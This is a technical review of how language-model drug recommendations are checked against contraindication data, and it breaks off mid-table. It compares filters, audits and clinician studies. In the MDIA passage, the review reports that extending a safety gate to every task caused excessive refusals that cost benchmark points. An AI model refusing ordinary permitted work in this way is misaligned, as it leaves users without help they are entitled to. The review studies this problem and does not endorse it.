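Du and colleagues ran the closest comparison, a small one with 114 questions about volunteers in an Alzheimer's study. They compared a plain lookup in PrimeKG with language models that read the graph facts. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen contraindicated drug as riskier than a randomly chosen drug that is not contraindicated. Guessing gives 0.5. The lookup scored 0.956, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.859 when it read the facts as text. But MindMap, which also gives graph evidence to a language model, scored 0.967.

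The lookup had an advantage because the correct answers also came from PrimeKG. The comparison measures how well each method recovers what is in the graph, and a lookup should be nearly perfect at that. The comparison can't show which method is better when the graph is wrong. The three methods also used different selections of evidence, so the gap between the two language-model methods may have little to do with how well the models interpret evidence.

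*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) found a much larger difference on a related task, finding contradictions between treatment guidelines for patients with several diseases. A program that translated the guidelines into formal logic and checked them by rule reached an F1 of 0.861, although about 20% of its translations contained errors. GPT-5, given the guideline text, reached 0.298. The language models were better at spotting guidelines that repeated each other, with F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.62. They found fewer conflicts as the researchers added irrelevant rules to the prompt, up to eight. Finding a conflict between two guidelines is harder than applying one written restriction to one patient, so the gap would probably be smaller for a question like whether a pregnant patient can take losartan.

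## Checking the drugs that the model has proposed

A post-check runs after the model has answered and before anyone acts on the answer. A program finds the drugs in the text, checks them against the stored restrictions and the facts about the patient, and then deletes a drug, adds a warning or prompts the model again. This catches some errors that a pre-screen can't, such as a wrong dose, because there is no dose to check until the model proposes one.

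It is less clear how many dangerous drugs these checks stop. The highest figures come from tests that used the same tables to filter the drugs and to score the results. On real hospital prescriptions, a checker with its own drug database found 26 of 37 problems. The hospital's old rules found 25, but raised far more false alarms.

### SafeRx-Agent's flags and verdicts

SafeRx-Agent, which Wang and colleagues built to recommend drugs for hospital patients, combines a program's lookup with a language model's judgement:

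1. A program picks the medical specialties that fit the patient's diagnoses, and a language model proposes drugs from the viewpoint of each.
2. The model merges the proposals and drops those with little support in the record.
3. A program looks up every pair of proposed drugs in a table of interactions from TWOSIDES, and every proposed drug and diagnosis in a table of contraindications from US labels. Each hit becomes a flag.
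4. The model reads the flags and decides which drugs to keep and which to remove.

If there are no flags, the program skips the last step. Skipping must have been rare, because the program called the model for this step 1.0 times per patient on average.

The model can keep a flagged drug. Under the prompt's instructions, it should prefer to keep a drug that the patient took before admission unless the interaction is severe. In a flagged pair, it should prefer to remove the drug that has more interactions overall and is less necessary. It should remove a contraindicated drug unless the patient already took it and the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

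These rules require more judgement than the prompt supports. Wang and colleagues say the decision takes the patient's context into account, but their published prompt contains only the proposed drugs, the earlier drugs and the two lists of flags. The model has to decide how necessary a drug is without seeing laboratory results or any diagnosis that didn't raise a flag. The number of interactions is also a weak guide, because a drug that interacts with many others isn't necessarily the more dangerous one in a given pair.

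Wang and colleagues tested the system on 1,586 patients from MIMIC-IV and compared its lists with what the doctors had prescribed. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Before the filter | After the filter | Doctors' prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindication rate | 0.78% | 0.28% | 0.43% |
| Interaction rate | 53.4% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Share of the doctors' drugs found (recall) | 38.4% | 31.6% | – |
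| Share of proposals that match the doctors' (precision) | 44.9% | 52.1% | – |
| Drugs per patient | 8.7 | 6.2 | 9.2 |

At face value, the filter made the model's lists safer than the doctors' own prescriptions. But about a quarter of the 2.5 drugs it deleted per patient were also on the doctors' lists. If most of the doctors' choices were sound, most of those deletions were mistakes. Random deletion would have removed more of the doctors' choices, since 40% to 45% of the original proposals matched them.

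### The effect of shorter lists

Part of the improvement follows from the way Wang and colleagues calculate the rates. For one patient, let $I$ be the number of flagged pairs in the model's list and $n$ the number of drugs that the doctors prescribed, with $n$ at least 2. The patient's interaction score is

$$\min\left(\frac{I}{n(n-1)/2},\ 1\right),$$

and the interaction rate is the average score over all patients. The denominator counts the pairs in the doctors' list, not the model's. Wang and colleagues chose it so that a model can't improve its rate by padding the list with harmless drugs. But it also means that a shorter list lowers the rate whichever drugs disappear.

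A list of 8.71 drugs has about 33.6 pairs, and a list of 6.18 drugs has about 16.0. Deleting drugs at random would therefore leave about 48% of the interacting pairs. The filter left 53% of the original interaction rate. The same calculation for all four models in the test gives:

| Model | Drugs left | Pairs left | Interaction rate left | Contraindication rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 48% | 53% | 36% |
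| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 83% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 47% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 76% | 68% | 84% |

For three of the models, the interaction rate fell slightly less than shorter lists alone would predict, so the fall from 53.4% to 28.2% is no evidence that the model picked out the dangerous combinations. This doesn't prove that the filter chose badly either, because the calculation uses average list lengths and the cap at 1 hides some of the improvement for patients who started with many interactions.

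The contraindication rate grows with the number of drugs, not the number of pairs. With GPT-5.2, deleting drugs at random would therefore have left about 71% of the original rate. Only 36% remained after filtering, so the filter clearly targeted the flagged drugs.

Qwen's recall rose from 32.8% to 34.2% after filtering, which is impossible if the filter only deletes drugs. The prompt allows the model to suggest a replacement for a drug it removes, so the program may have used some of these replacements. Or the two figures may come from separate runs, in which case chance accounts for part of the difference.

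### Scoring with the table that did the filtering

Even the fall in contraindications is hard to interpret, because the score comes from the same table that was used to flag the drugs. A program that deleted every flagged drug would score zero, however many errors the table contained. On MIMIC-III, the smaller database, three of the four models did score zero, while the doctors' own prescriptions scored 0.23%. Either the doctors had prescribed some unsafe drugs or the table had flagged some acceptable ones, and the score doesn't show which.

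The score measures how closely the model followed the table. It can't reveal a danger that the table lacks, such as the risk in pregnancy described in losartan's boxed warning.

The comparison with the doctors also depends on list length. The filtered GPT-5.2 lists were a third shorter than the doctors', but contained about as many flagged contraindications per drug (0.42% against 0.43%).

*HEM-Med* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that recommends drugs for intensive-care patients and subtracts a penalty for each interacting pair. Using data from 149 US hospitals, the paper reports that 12.5% of recommended pairs interacted without the penalty and 8.3% with it. The penalty and the reported rate apparently use the same interaction data, so some fall was almost certain. However, the rate is a percentage of the pairs the program recommends, so a shorter list doesn't automatically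 lower it.

By this measure, the doctors' prescriptions had an interaction rate of 11.7%, compared with 30.1% in Wang and colleagues' test. The patients, interaction tables and drug categories all differ. An interaction rate therefore means little without the table used to calculate it, and the two figures don't show which doctors prescribed more safely.

Xiao and colleagues reduce the penalty for pairs of drugs that doctors often prescribe together, which is worth copying. With the penalty, agreement with the doctors' choices rose from an F1 of 41.8% to 45.3%, whereas SafeRx-Agent's filter lowered F1 with GPT-5.2 from 41.4% to 39.3%.

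A fairer test of a filter would score its output against a source the filter never used, preferably a pharmacist's review. It would also compare that score with the scores of lists that had the same number of drugs removed at random. Wang and colleagues leave clinicians' review to future work.

### An audit of 100 inpatient records

Zhu and colleagues involved a pharmacist. Their checker, PharmGraph-Auditor, examines prescriptions that doctors have already written, but the same procedure could check a model's proposals. A language model first splits the prescription into separate checks, such as one for the dose and one for contraindications. A program with fixed rules then writes the database queries, so the model can't invent database fields. Finally, the model compares the retrieved facts with the patient's details and writes a report that links every finding to its source text.

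Zhu and colleagues ran it on the same 100 inpatient records as the hospital's old rule system, with these results for the 37 known problems:

| Method | Problems found | Problems missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's rule system | 25 | 12 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 11 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

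PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the old rules, a difference too small to mean anything. Its clear advantage is that it raised 9 false alarms, compared with 23 for the rules. It also found most of the problems in special patient groups, such as people with poor kidney function, where the rules found none. Since its total was only one higher, it must have missed some problems that the rules caught, so a hospital might benefit from running both.

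Most of the remaining false alarms were probably unrelated to danger. Precision in the indication checks was only 0.46, which fits six correct alerts out of 13 and would account for seven of the nine false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trace many of these to saline, which hospitals use to dissolve drugs and flush lines. Package inserts don't list these uses as indications, so the model reported a mismatch. A post-check limited to contraindications, interactions and doses would have avoided such alerts.

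The comparison is still biased towards PharmGraph-Auditor, because the pharmacist set the reference answers using the system's own database. If the old rules flagged a real danger that was missing from the database, the warning may have counted as a false alarm. The pharmacist's perfect precision shows only that the pharmacist stood by the earlier findings.

An earlier paper, *Rx Strategist* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), used a stronger reference standard to test a program that checks indications and doses. A council of three experienced hospital pharmacists decided the correct answers, and the study compared both the program and three individual pharmacists with the council.

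PharmGraph-Auditor missed 11 problems. The pharmacist, who had access to the same database, found at least some of them by reading facts that the program could also retrieve. A more complete database would not have helped with those, because the fault lay in the patient's facts, the queries or the model's reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the checker on more than 1,000 invented prescriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to break specific rules in package inserts.

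| Information for the model | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts retrieved by separate checks | 79.2% | 95.0% | $0.0225 |
| the whole package insert | 57.6% | 76.5% | $0.0250 |
| none | 39.3% | 52.3% | $0.0055 |

Retrieving a few facts was cheaper and more accurate than giving the model the whole document. But recall was 95% on the invented errors and only 70% on real records. Each invented error contradicts a particular line of the insert, and the case probably states the relevant patient facts plainly, whereas in a hospital record they may be anywhere in the notes. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone who plans to use such a checker.

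### Thirty questions and a small graph

In an evaluation published in August 2026, Ryzhenko and colleagues posed the check as a question, such as whether a patient with a certain condition can take a certain drug. They compared two ways to help Gemini 3 Flash answer 30 such questions. In ordinary retrieval, a program finds the three documents most similar to the question and adds them to the prompt. In GraphRAG, the program looks up the drug and the patient's conditions in a graph and adds the connected facts.

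GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 1 against an expert's answer. GraphRAG averaged 0.545 and ordinary retrieval 0.443. GraphRAG scored higher on 20 questions and lower on 10, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Both methods took about six seconds per question.

The gain may not be due to the graph facts alone, because the GraphRAG program also fetched their source documents. A score of 0.545 is low for a safety check, but it is an average grade and doesn't mean that 45.5% of the answers were dangerous. The questions were invented, and the team has not yet tried the system on patient records.

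GraphRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval on some questions, in two cases because the program failed to identify the drug and the lookup returned nothing. Ordinary retrieval could still find similar text. A post-check that treated an empty result as "no contraindications" would approve any drug whose name it didn't recognise.

The system also ranks drugs, but it never excludes one. It adds up the confidence of each "treats" edge between the drug and the patient's conditions, and subtracts twice the confidence of each contraindication:

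$$S = \sum_{\text{treats}} \text{confidence} \; - \; 2 \sum_{\text{contraindicated}} \text{confidence}.$$

The program then adjusts the score for laboratory values. In the team's example, ibuprofen treats a patient's headache (0.9) and fever (0.8) but is contraindicated because of gastritis (0.6), which gives a score of 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. The patient also has high creatinine, which ibuprofen can raise, so the program subtracts another 2.1. The final score is −1.6, and the program either hides ibuprofen or puts it at the bottom of the list with a warning.

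The same formula can recommend a contraindicated drug if the drug treats enough of the patient's conditions. Suppose a pregnant woman has high blood pressure, heart failure and diabetic kidney disease, and each edge from losartan has a confidence of 0.9. Losartan gains 2.7 for the three conditions and loses 1.8 for the pregnancy, so its score is +0.9. The confidence measures the certainty of a fact, not how much harm the drug could do. The formula also uses the same multiplier for every patient. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *RES-MR* by training a model with a separate risk limit for each patient.

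### MDIA's gate and its refusals

Sometimes the dangerous recommendation is already in the user's input. For example, the system in *MDIA* might have to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Loperamide is contraindicated for diarrhoea with fever, so an accurate translation would pass on dangerous advice. A pre-screen of candidate drugs would not help, because the user has not asked the model to choose a drug.

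MDIA's gate checks the drugs in the source material before the model writes the document. Where a refusal would be too strong, the model adds a warning in the document's language, such as Swahili.

The gate relies on a short table of well-known dangers, including anti-inflammatory painkillers with gastrointestinal bleeding, isotretinoin in pregnancy, beta-blockers in worsening asthma and ACE inhibitors in pregnancy. The published examples do not include losartan's class, so a program that applied them literally would block lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, for a pregnant woman but allow losartan. Since the gate consists largely of instructions to a language model, the model might block losartan too, but this is not guaranteed.

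MDIA's developers attribute to the gate a gain of 2.2 points on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases from clinicians' conversations with AI, and a gain of 5.0 points on the cases that try to provoke unsafe answers. The statistical uncertainty of a single overall score was also about 2.2 points, so the overall gain could be due to chance. The benchmark grades the whole answer, so it measures drug safety only imprecisely.

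When the developers extended the gate to every kind of task, refusals caused a 13.8-point loss, but they measured this in a preview of only 50 cases, with an uncertainty of about 7 points. The developers warn against such previews. Another of their changes seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 cases, then lost 2.5 on all 525. The refusals were probably a real problem, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

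The position of the check also mattered. In one version, the developers added a separate safety reviewer early in the process, and its output replaced the information that earlier steps had collected. In another, they made the drug check the first action, which left less room for gathering evidence. Scores fell in both versions. A check should add its findings to the patient's information without replacing what is already there.

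### Sending a rejected drug back

Deleting an unsafe drug can leave the patient with no recommendation. If losartan was the model's only proposal, the woman has no proposed treatment for her high blood pressure. SafeRx-Agent stops after deleting the drug, while the system in *Trust but Verify* returns the rejected drug to the model and lets it try up to three more times. If the model finds no safe option, it reports that.

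The test of this check used 103 multiple-choice questions whose standard answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning. One example is the painkiller rofecoxib, withdrawn in 2004. The check searched the web instead of a graph. It reduced the share of questions on which five open models chose the outdated answer from 77–97% to 26–34%. A broader error rate, which seems to count other definite answers as well, fell from 90–99% to 36–41%.

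That is a large improvement, but the check still let through about three in ten of these answers. One likely reason is that it returns "safe" whenever its search finds no sign of a withdrawal, even if the search was poor. Some of the remaining answers may also be acceptable, since a drug with a boxed warning, such as losartan, can stay on the market.

The test can't measure false blocks, because a system that refused every question would have made no errors. A useful test would include questions with safe answers and count how often the check rejected those answers.

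Retries reduce refusals but give unsafe drugs more chances to get through. Suppose the model proposes an unsafe drug with probability $u$ and the check misses an unsafe drug with probability $m$. With no retries, an unsafe drug gets through in $um$ of cases, and the patient gets no recommendation in $q = u(1-m)$. With up to three retries and the same probabilities each time, the share of unsafe recommendations becomes

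$$um\,(1 + q + q^2 + q^3).$$

If $u$ is 30% and $m$ is 23%, retrying reduces the share of patients with no recommendation from 23% to 0.3%, but raises the share with an unsafe recommendation from 6.9% to 8.9%. In practice, the model receives the name of the rejected drug and may do better on the next attempt. But it may do worse if the remaining unsafe choices are ones the check can't recognise. It makes sense to allow one or two retries and then pass the case to a pharmacist.

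### Before the model, after it, or both

None of these teams ran the same check both before and after the model on the same patients, so this report has to compare the two methods mainly by how they work.

| | Pre-screen | Post-check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed risks | can't check doses or drugs outside the candidate list | can miss drugs that it fails to recognise in the answer |
| False blocks | a deleted drug never reaches the model | the model or a pharmacist can reconsider a rejected drug |
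| Cost | one lookup for each candidate | one lookup for each proposed drug, and a further model call for each retry |
| Traceability | records what the program removed | also records what the model would have recommended |

The clearest reason to add a post-check is that the model can recommend too high a dose of a drug that passed the pre-screen. For example, losartan can pass for a man with high blood pressure, and the model can then recommend 150 mg a day, above the 100 mg limit for that use. A post-check can also catch drugs that are unsafe or less effective together. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a 59-year-old woman takes abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampin for tuberculosis. Each drug suits its disease, but rifampin speeds up an enzyme that breaks down abemaciclib, so too little of the cancer drug may remain in her blood. A pre-screen can catch this interaction only if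 one of the drugs is already in her record.

A post-check is harder to run on free text. A program that searched only for drug names would miss "You could ask about an ARB", which recommends losartan's class, and would mistake "stop taking losartan" for a recommendation to take it. It is easier to have the model return its recommendations separately in a fixed format, with the drug, the dose and whether to start or stop it, and to check that the explanation mentions no other treatment.

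Lookups take very little time in either position. SafeRx-Agent's took less than a hundredth of a second, and having the model judge the flags added 1.8 seconds to a process that took almost 28. Retries take more time and money because the model has to write a new answer, so removing the obvious dangers beforehand can save both.

A second check that uses the same graph and the same patient facts as the first will mostly miss the same risks. If each check misses 23% of the risks, the two together will still miss close to 23%, whereas two independent checks would together miss only about 5%. The post-check should therefore use a different source, such as the full text of the drug's label, including its boxed warning. A full label is too long to add to the prompt for every candidate, but it is manageable for the one or two drugs that the model proposes.

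For the woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, the pre-screen would remove losartan and lisinopril from the candidates. The model might then choose labetalol and tell her to keep taking ibuprofen for her back. The post-check covers the whole answer, so it can block the advice about ibuprofen, which was never a candidate, and check the dose of labetalol.

The software also needs to respond safely when a check fails. In *Trust but Verify*, between 14% and 26% of the calls to the system's components failed. MDIA's developers found that their software silently took a default route whenever a model wrapped its verdict in extra formatting. A drug check should default to "not checked", and the software should hold back the recommendation until the check has run.

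The records from both checks can show where a fault lies. If the model proposes losartan after the pre-screen has removed it, the model has gone outside its list. If losartan was still on the list, the pre-screen was missing either the restriction on the drug or the patient's pregnancy, and the team can look up which.

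## When a match should not block the drug

A screening program can correctly match a patient to a restriction on an up-to-date drug label and still lead to a harmful decision. One case in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure who was taking verapamil, a heart drug that can make heart failure worse. The language model flagged the conflict and recommended stopping verapamil immediately. But the woman also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular and often fast heartbeat, and the verapamil may have been keeping her heart rate down. Of the 178 failures recorded in the study, a clinician rated only this one as potentially severe.

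The model correctly identified the contraindication, but it should not have recommended a change without checking why she took the drug and what would replace it.

### Weighing benefit against harm

A doctor who considers a flagged drug has to compare it with the best alternative, which may be another drug or no drug at all. Write $b(x)$ for the expected benefit of an option $x$ and $h(x)$ for its expected harm. The flagged drug $d$ is justified over the best alternative $a$ if

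$$b(d) - b(a) > h(d) - h(a).$$

If the alternative is harmless, $h(a)$ is zero, and the drug's extra benefit has to exceed its whole expected harm. A contraindication amounts to a judgement that it almost never does. That judgement usually assumes the patient has a reasonable alternative, and some patients don't.

Epilepsy in pregnancy is a hard case because both treating it and leaving it untreated can be dangerous. Severe seizures can injure or kill the mother and harm the fetus. Valproate is among the most effective drugs for some kinds of epilepsy, but European regulators estimate that about one in ten children exposed to it in the womb has a physical birth defect and three or four in ten have developmental problems. They prohibit its use for epilepsy in pregnancy unless no other treatment is suitable. The US label makes a similar exception for epilepsy but contraindicates valproate outright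 for preventing migraine in pregnancy.

Take two pregnant women with epilepsy. One has never tried lamotrigine, a safer drug in pregnancy. The other has tried lamotrigine and levetiracetam, another safer option, and still had severe seizures on both. The percentages here are invented:

| | Alternatives untried | Alternatives failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dangerous seizures on valproate | 10% | 10% |
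| Chance of dangerous seizures on the best alternative | 15% | 80% |
| Extra chance of serious harm to the child from valproate | 35 points | 35 points |

Let $w$ be how bad dangerous seizures are compared with serious harm to the child. Valproate is justified if $w$ times the reduction in seizure risk exceeds 0.35. For the first woman, the reduction is 5 percentage points, so $w$ must exceed 7. For the second, it is 70 percentage points, so $w$ need only exceed 0.5. Drug labels don't include a value for $w$, which is for the woman and her doctor to judge.

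A yes/no edge between valproate and pregnancy would remove the drug for both women, which is probably right for the first but may be wrong for the second. If the graph also stored the milder pregnancy warnings for lamotrigine and levetiracetam as yes/no edges, the screen would remove all three drugs for both women. The edge is even more dangerous if either woman already takes valproate and the program turns "blocked" into advice to stop, because stopping suddenly can cause prolonged and sometimes fatal seizures.

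A restriction node could store the details the edge leaves out: the indication, the exception for patients with no suitable alternative, and an instruction not to stop the drug without a specialist. The program would also need a record of the drugs the woman has tried. GAP's patient graph could record that lamotrigine failed. Even then, the program should refer the second woman to a specialist rather than approve valproate.

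### Medication reviews for 277 NHS patients

The NHS researchers tested how well a language model makes such judgements from real records. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to find medication problems in the coded records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside and propose what to do about them. The model had no drug database or guidelines to consult. A clinician then judged its answers for 277 patients, a sample the researchers chose to include many complicated cases.

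The clinician found problems in 206 of the 277 patients, and the model had flagged all 206. It also correctly cleared 59 of the 71 patients without problems, a specificity of 83.1%. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct intervention for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly cleared, the model was fully correct for 130 of the 277 (46.9%).

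The model's perfect detection rate is probably inflated, because the clinician saw the model's answers while judging them. The researchers ran the model ten more times per patient to measure how consistent its answers were. From this they calculated that it should have been about 87.8% accurate on whether a patient needed an intervention, but it scored 95.7% against the clinician's verdicts. The difference suggests that seeing the answers influenced the clinician.

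The prompt may have caused some of the bad advice. It required specific actions rather than a vague review, and one of its examples of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately". That example was about the danger of combining verapamil with a beta-blocker, but the model gave almost the same advice to the woman with heart failure.

### Five kinds of failure

The researchers sorted the 178 failures, which affected 148 patients, into five types. Only 25 were factual errors. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge to the patient's situation.

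| Type | Failures | Example | Could a graph check have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | withheld methotrexate because of an interaction with naproxen, without consulting the specialist | in up to 9 cases, where the model overlooked a specific danger |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | proposed restarting four kinds of heart drug for a frail 80-year-old | sometimes, with more exact limits |
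| Misunderstanding of NHS practice | 30 | treated two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate, although together they made up the intended dose | rarely |
| Factual error | 25 | described Monomil XL, an angina drug, as containing clopidogrel | mostly |
| Unsafe order of steps | 23 | stopped amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually | only if the graph stores how to stop a drug |

The researchers conclude that a bigger knowledge base would not address most of these failures. A graph could still have helped with somewhat more than the 14% that were factual errors. In nine of the 51 cases of overconfidence, the model missed a specific concern, such as a patient taking methotrexate without folic acid, which a simple rule can find. Adding these nine to the 25 factual errors gives 34 failures, or 19%.

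A detailed graph could also have prevented some of the errors the model made with guidelines. For a 68-year-old man on the blood thinner apixaban, the model recommended a lower dose because of his creatinine level, although the guideline also requires old age or low body weight. In another case, it warned of muscle damage from low-dose atorvastatin taken with amlodipine, an interaction that matters only with simvastatin or high doses of atorvastatin. Neither patient would have matched a restriction that included all its conditions.

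Another of the model's frequent mistakes was treating creams and gels as if they carried the same risks as tablets, even though much less of the drug reaches the bloodstream from a cream or gel. Screening against a contraindication edge that leaves out the route of administration would have repeated this mistake.

A drug graph would not have helped the frail 80-year-old who had stopped aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker nine months earlier. The clinician saw stopping them as reasonable care near the end of life, but all four have a sound indication in someone with her heart disease. The records contained no free-text notes, so neither the model nor a graph would have had access to what she and her doctors had agreed.

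In other failures, the model gave a correct warning but recommended steps in the wrong order. A severely obese woman was taking a combined contraceptive pill, and the model recommended stopping it before discussing a replacement, which would have left her without contraception. A safeguard that only blocks drugs can cause the same gap, so its message should include what to arrange first.

The clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. These were reviews of long-term medicines, though, and mistakes in emergency prescribing could be worse.

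### Where clinicians disagree with fixed rules

The same study compared the clinician's judgement with eight prescribing safety indicators, fixed rules that experts wrote to find risky prescriptions in GP records. Much like a graph check, they match a drug with a condition, a second drug or a missing test.

| Indicator | Patients | Clinician agreed that it called for action |
|---|---|---|
| anti-inflammatory painkiller with a peptic ulcer | 9 | 9 |
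| verapamil or diltiazem with heart failure | 6 | 6 |
| methotrexate without folic acid | 9 | 7 |
| warfarin with an antibiotic | 10 | 7 |
| combined hormonal contraception with severe obesity | 9 | 6 |
| beta-blocker with asthma | 10 | 6 |
| antipsychotic with dementia | 9 | 5 |
| methotrexate without liver tests | 10 | 5 |

Overall, the clinician agreed in 51 of 73 cases (69.9%), although the rows add up to only 72. In 20 of the 22 disagreements, the patient had another problem that needed attention, so the rules usually found complicated patients even when they flagged the wrong problem.

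The two rules with full agreement are natural candidates for a strict block, but with only 15 patients, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 20%. Agreeing that a drug is a problem also doesn't determine what to do about it. The clinician agreed with all six alerts about verapamil or diltiazem in heart failure, yet the advice to stop verapamil at once was the most dangerous in the study.

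The clinician saw no need to act in four out of ten patients with asthma who were taking a beta-blocker. This is surprising because the label for labetalol, a beta-blocker, lists asthma as an outright contraindication. But these patients were already taking the drug and may have tolerated it for years. A pre-screen is used to decide whether to start a drug, and a clinician might well be stricter about that.

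### Overridden alerts

Doctors reject far more alerts than this in everyday practice. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors ignore or override as many as 95% of safety alerts of all kinds. The figure for PREFASEG's alerts about drugs that can harm a fetus was 66%.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors are careless or the alerts are bad. Suppose 48 of every 100 alerts are false, as with the old hospital rule checker that Zhu and colleagues tested. Doctors who override 95 of the 100 must be dismissing at least 47 genuine problems. If only five in 100 alerts are genuine, all 95 overrides could be correct. In general, if doctors override a share $o$ of alerts and a share $f$ of the alerts is false, the share of alerts that they wrongly override is at least

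$$o - f$$

whenever $o$ is larger than $f$.

In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists in Shanghai received alerts from a language model that could look up package inserts. They overrode 11 of 77 alerts (14%), and senior colleagues judged ten of those overrides correct. But the junior pharmacists also accepted five of the 15 false alarms.

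These pharmacists reviewed a sample in which 29% of the prescriptions had a problem, so most of the alerts were genuine. Liu and colleagues calculate that the model's precision would fall from about 80% to 53% if one prescription in ten had a problem, and to 35% if one in twenty did. That many false alarms could cause alert fatigue. The sample contained no confirmed contraindications or harmful interactions, so the figures describe alerts about indications, doses and duplicate drugs.

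### Absolute blocks and graded warnings

If clinicians rejected nearly half of a rule's alerts, it might seem obvious that the rule should only warn. But the choice also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a share $p$ of flagged patients should have the drug anyway. Blocking it costs each of them a loss $L$, and allowing it causes each of the others an average harm $H$. Blocking everyone is better than allowing everyone if

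$$\frac{H}{L} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 40%, as for beta-blockers in asthma, the right-hand side is about 0.67. Most people with high blood pressure and asthma can take one of several other drugs, so $L$ is small, while a severe asthma attack can kill. A block makes sense for them even though four in ten alerts were unnecessary. $L$ is much larger for the pregnant woman who can't take losartan or lisinopril, because a block would also rule out labetalol, so the same rule should produce a warning.

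A warning can do better than either policy if a clinician correctly decides which patients should get the drug, which is the main argument for having few absolute blocks. Alert fatigue weakens this argument, so the program also has to suppress pointless warnings, such as PharmGraph-Auditor's about saline.

When a patient uses a chatbot alone, no clinician sees the warning, and the patient may not know whether an earlier drug failed or how to weigh a one-in-ten risk of birth defects. Strict blocking is safer in this case if the program refers the patient to someone who can reconsider the drug. The referral reduces $L$ from the harm of losing the treatment to the harm of delaying it. If the delay does a tenth as much harm, the threshold for blocking falls from 0.67 to 0.067.

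The same restriction could therefore lead to different actions:

| Restriction | Clinician present | Patient alone |
|---|---|---|
| valproate for migraine in pregnancy | block | block and refer |
| valproate for epilepsy in pregnancy | require a reason and a specialist's agreement | refer urgently, and warn against stopping suddenly |
| losartan with lithium | show "monitor lithium" | refer unless monitoring is already in place |
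| low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine | no alert | no alert |

Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, propose a similar division for software that detects drug side effects. Clinicians would get the supporting text, a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a recommended next step. Patients would get plain advice on whether to look after themselves, contact a clinic or seek urgent care. They also propose logging overrides so that a team can find rules that clinicians keep rejecting. Nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. A program that adopts it should show severity as well as confidence.

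Utah has begun to write stricter rules for prescribing without a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) evaluates a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The software can renew only about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need regular laboratory tests. These exclusions remove many of the cases where a missing fact would be most dangerous.

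In May 2026, the office proposed further limits, including taking flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list and banning automatic renewal of short courses of steroids. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase bleeding, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations. A single "yes" would send the request to a physician. This is much stricter than a warning, and many of these patients could safely continue the drug, but the referral usually causes only a delay.

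The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record or, failing that, a call with a clinician. Pharmacy data alone can miss a recent pregnancy or new kidney disease. The office instead recommended encouraging patients to share their records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict requirement could leave some of them without their medicines. Refusing a renewal can also be dangerous. The office cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicines contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

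### Who may overrule the check

In a hospital, the pharmacist or doctor normally makes the final decision, and trials suggest that a person working with the model does better than either alone. The pharmacists in Shanghai found 34 of 62 faulty prescriptions on their own, but with the model they found 61 in about half the time. The model alone found all 62 but also flagged 15 sound prescriptions. The pharmacists dismissed ten of those false alarms but missed one genuine problem.

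The model missed nothing in this sample, so the trial couldn't show whether the pharmacists would catch a mistake it let through. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may stop checking prescriptions that have no alert. A hospital could test for this by regularly reviewing a sample of unflagged prescriptions.

Ong and colleagues tested harder cases in Singapore, using 40 invented patient histories that contained 91 errors. Six pharmacists identified 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. The differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. Of the errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone caught 52% and the pharmacists with the model caught 66%. But on wrong dosing, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when they had the model's help. Bad advice from the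 model may have led them to abandon correct answers, and being allowed to overrule a model is of limited use to people who don't know when to do it.

Utah's pilot for new acne prescriptions, which Nolla Health announced in October 2026, gradually moves physician review from before the prescription to after it. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the software can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. The limit to skin treatments excludes isotretinoin capsules, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Some acne creams and gels also have pregnancy restrictions, so the software still has to ask about pregnancy.

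ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
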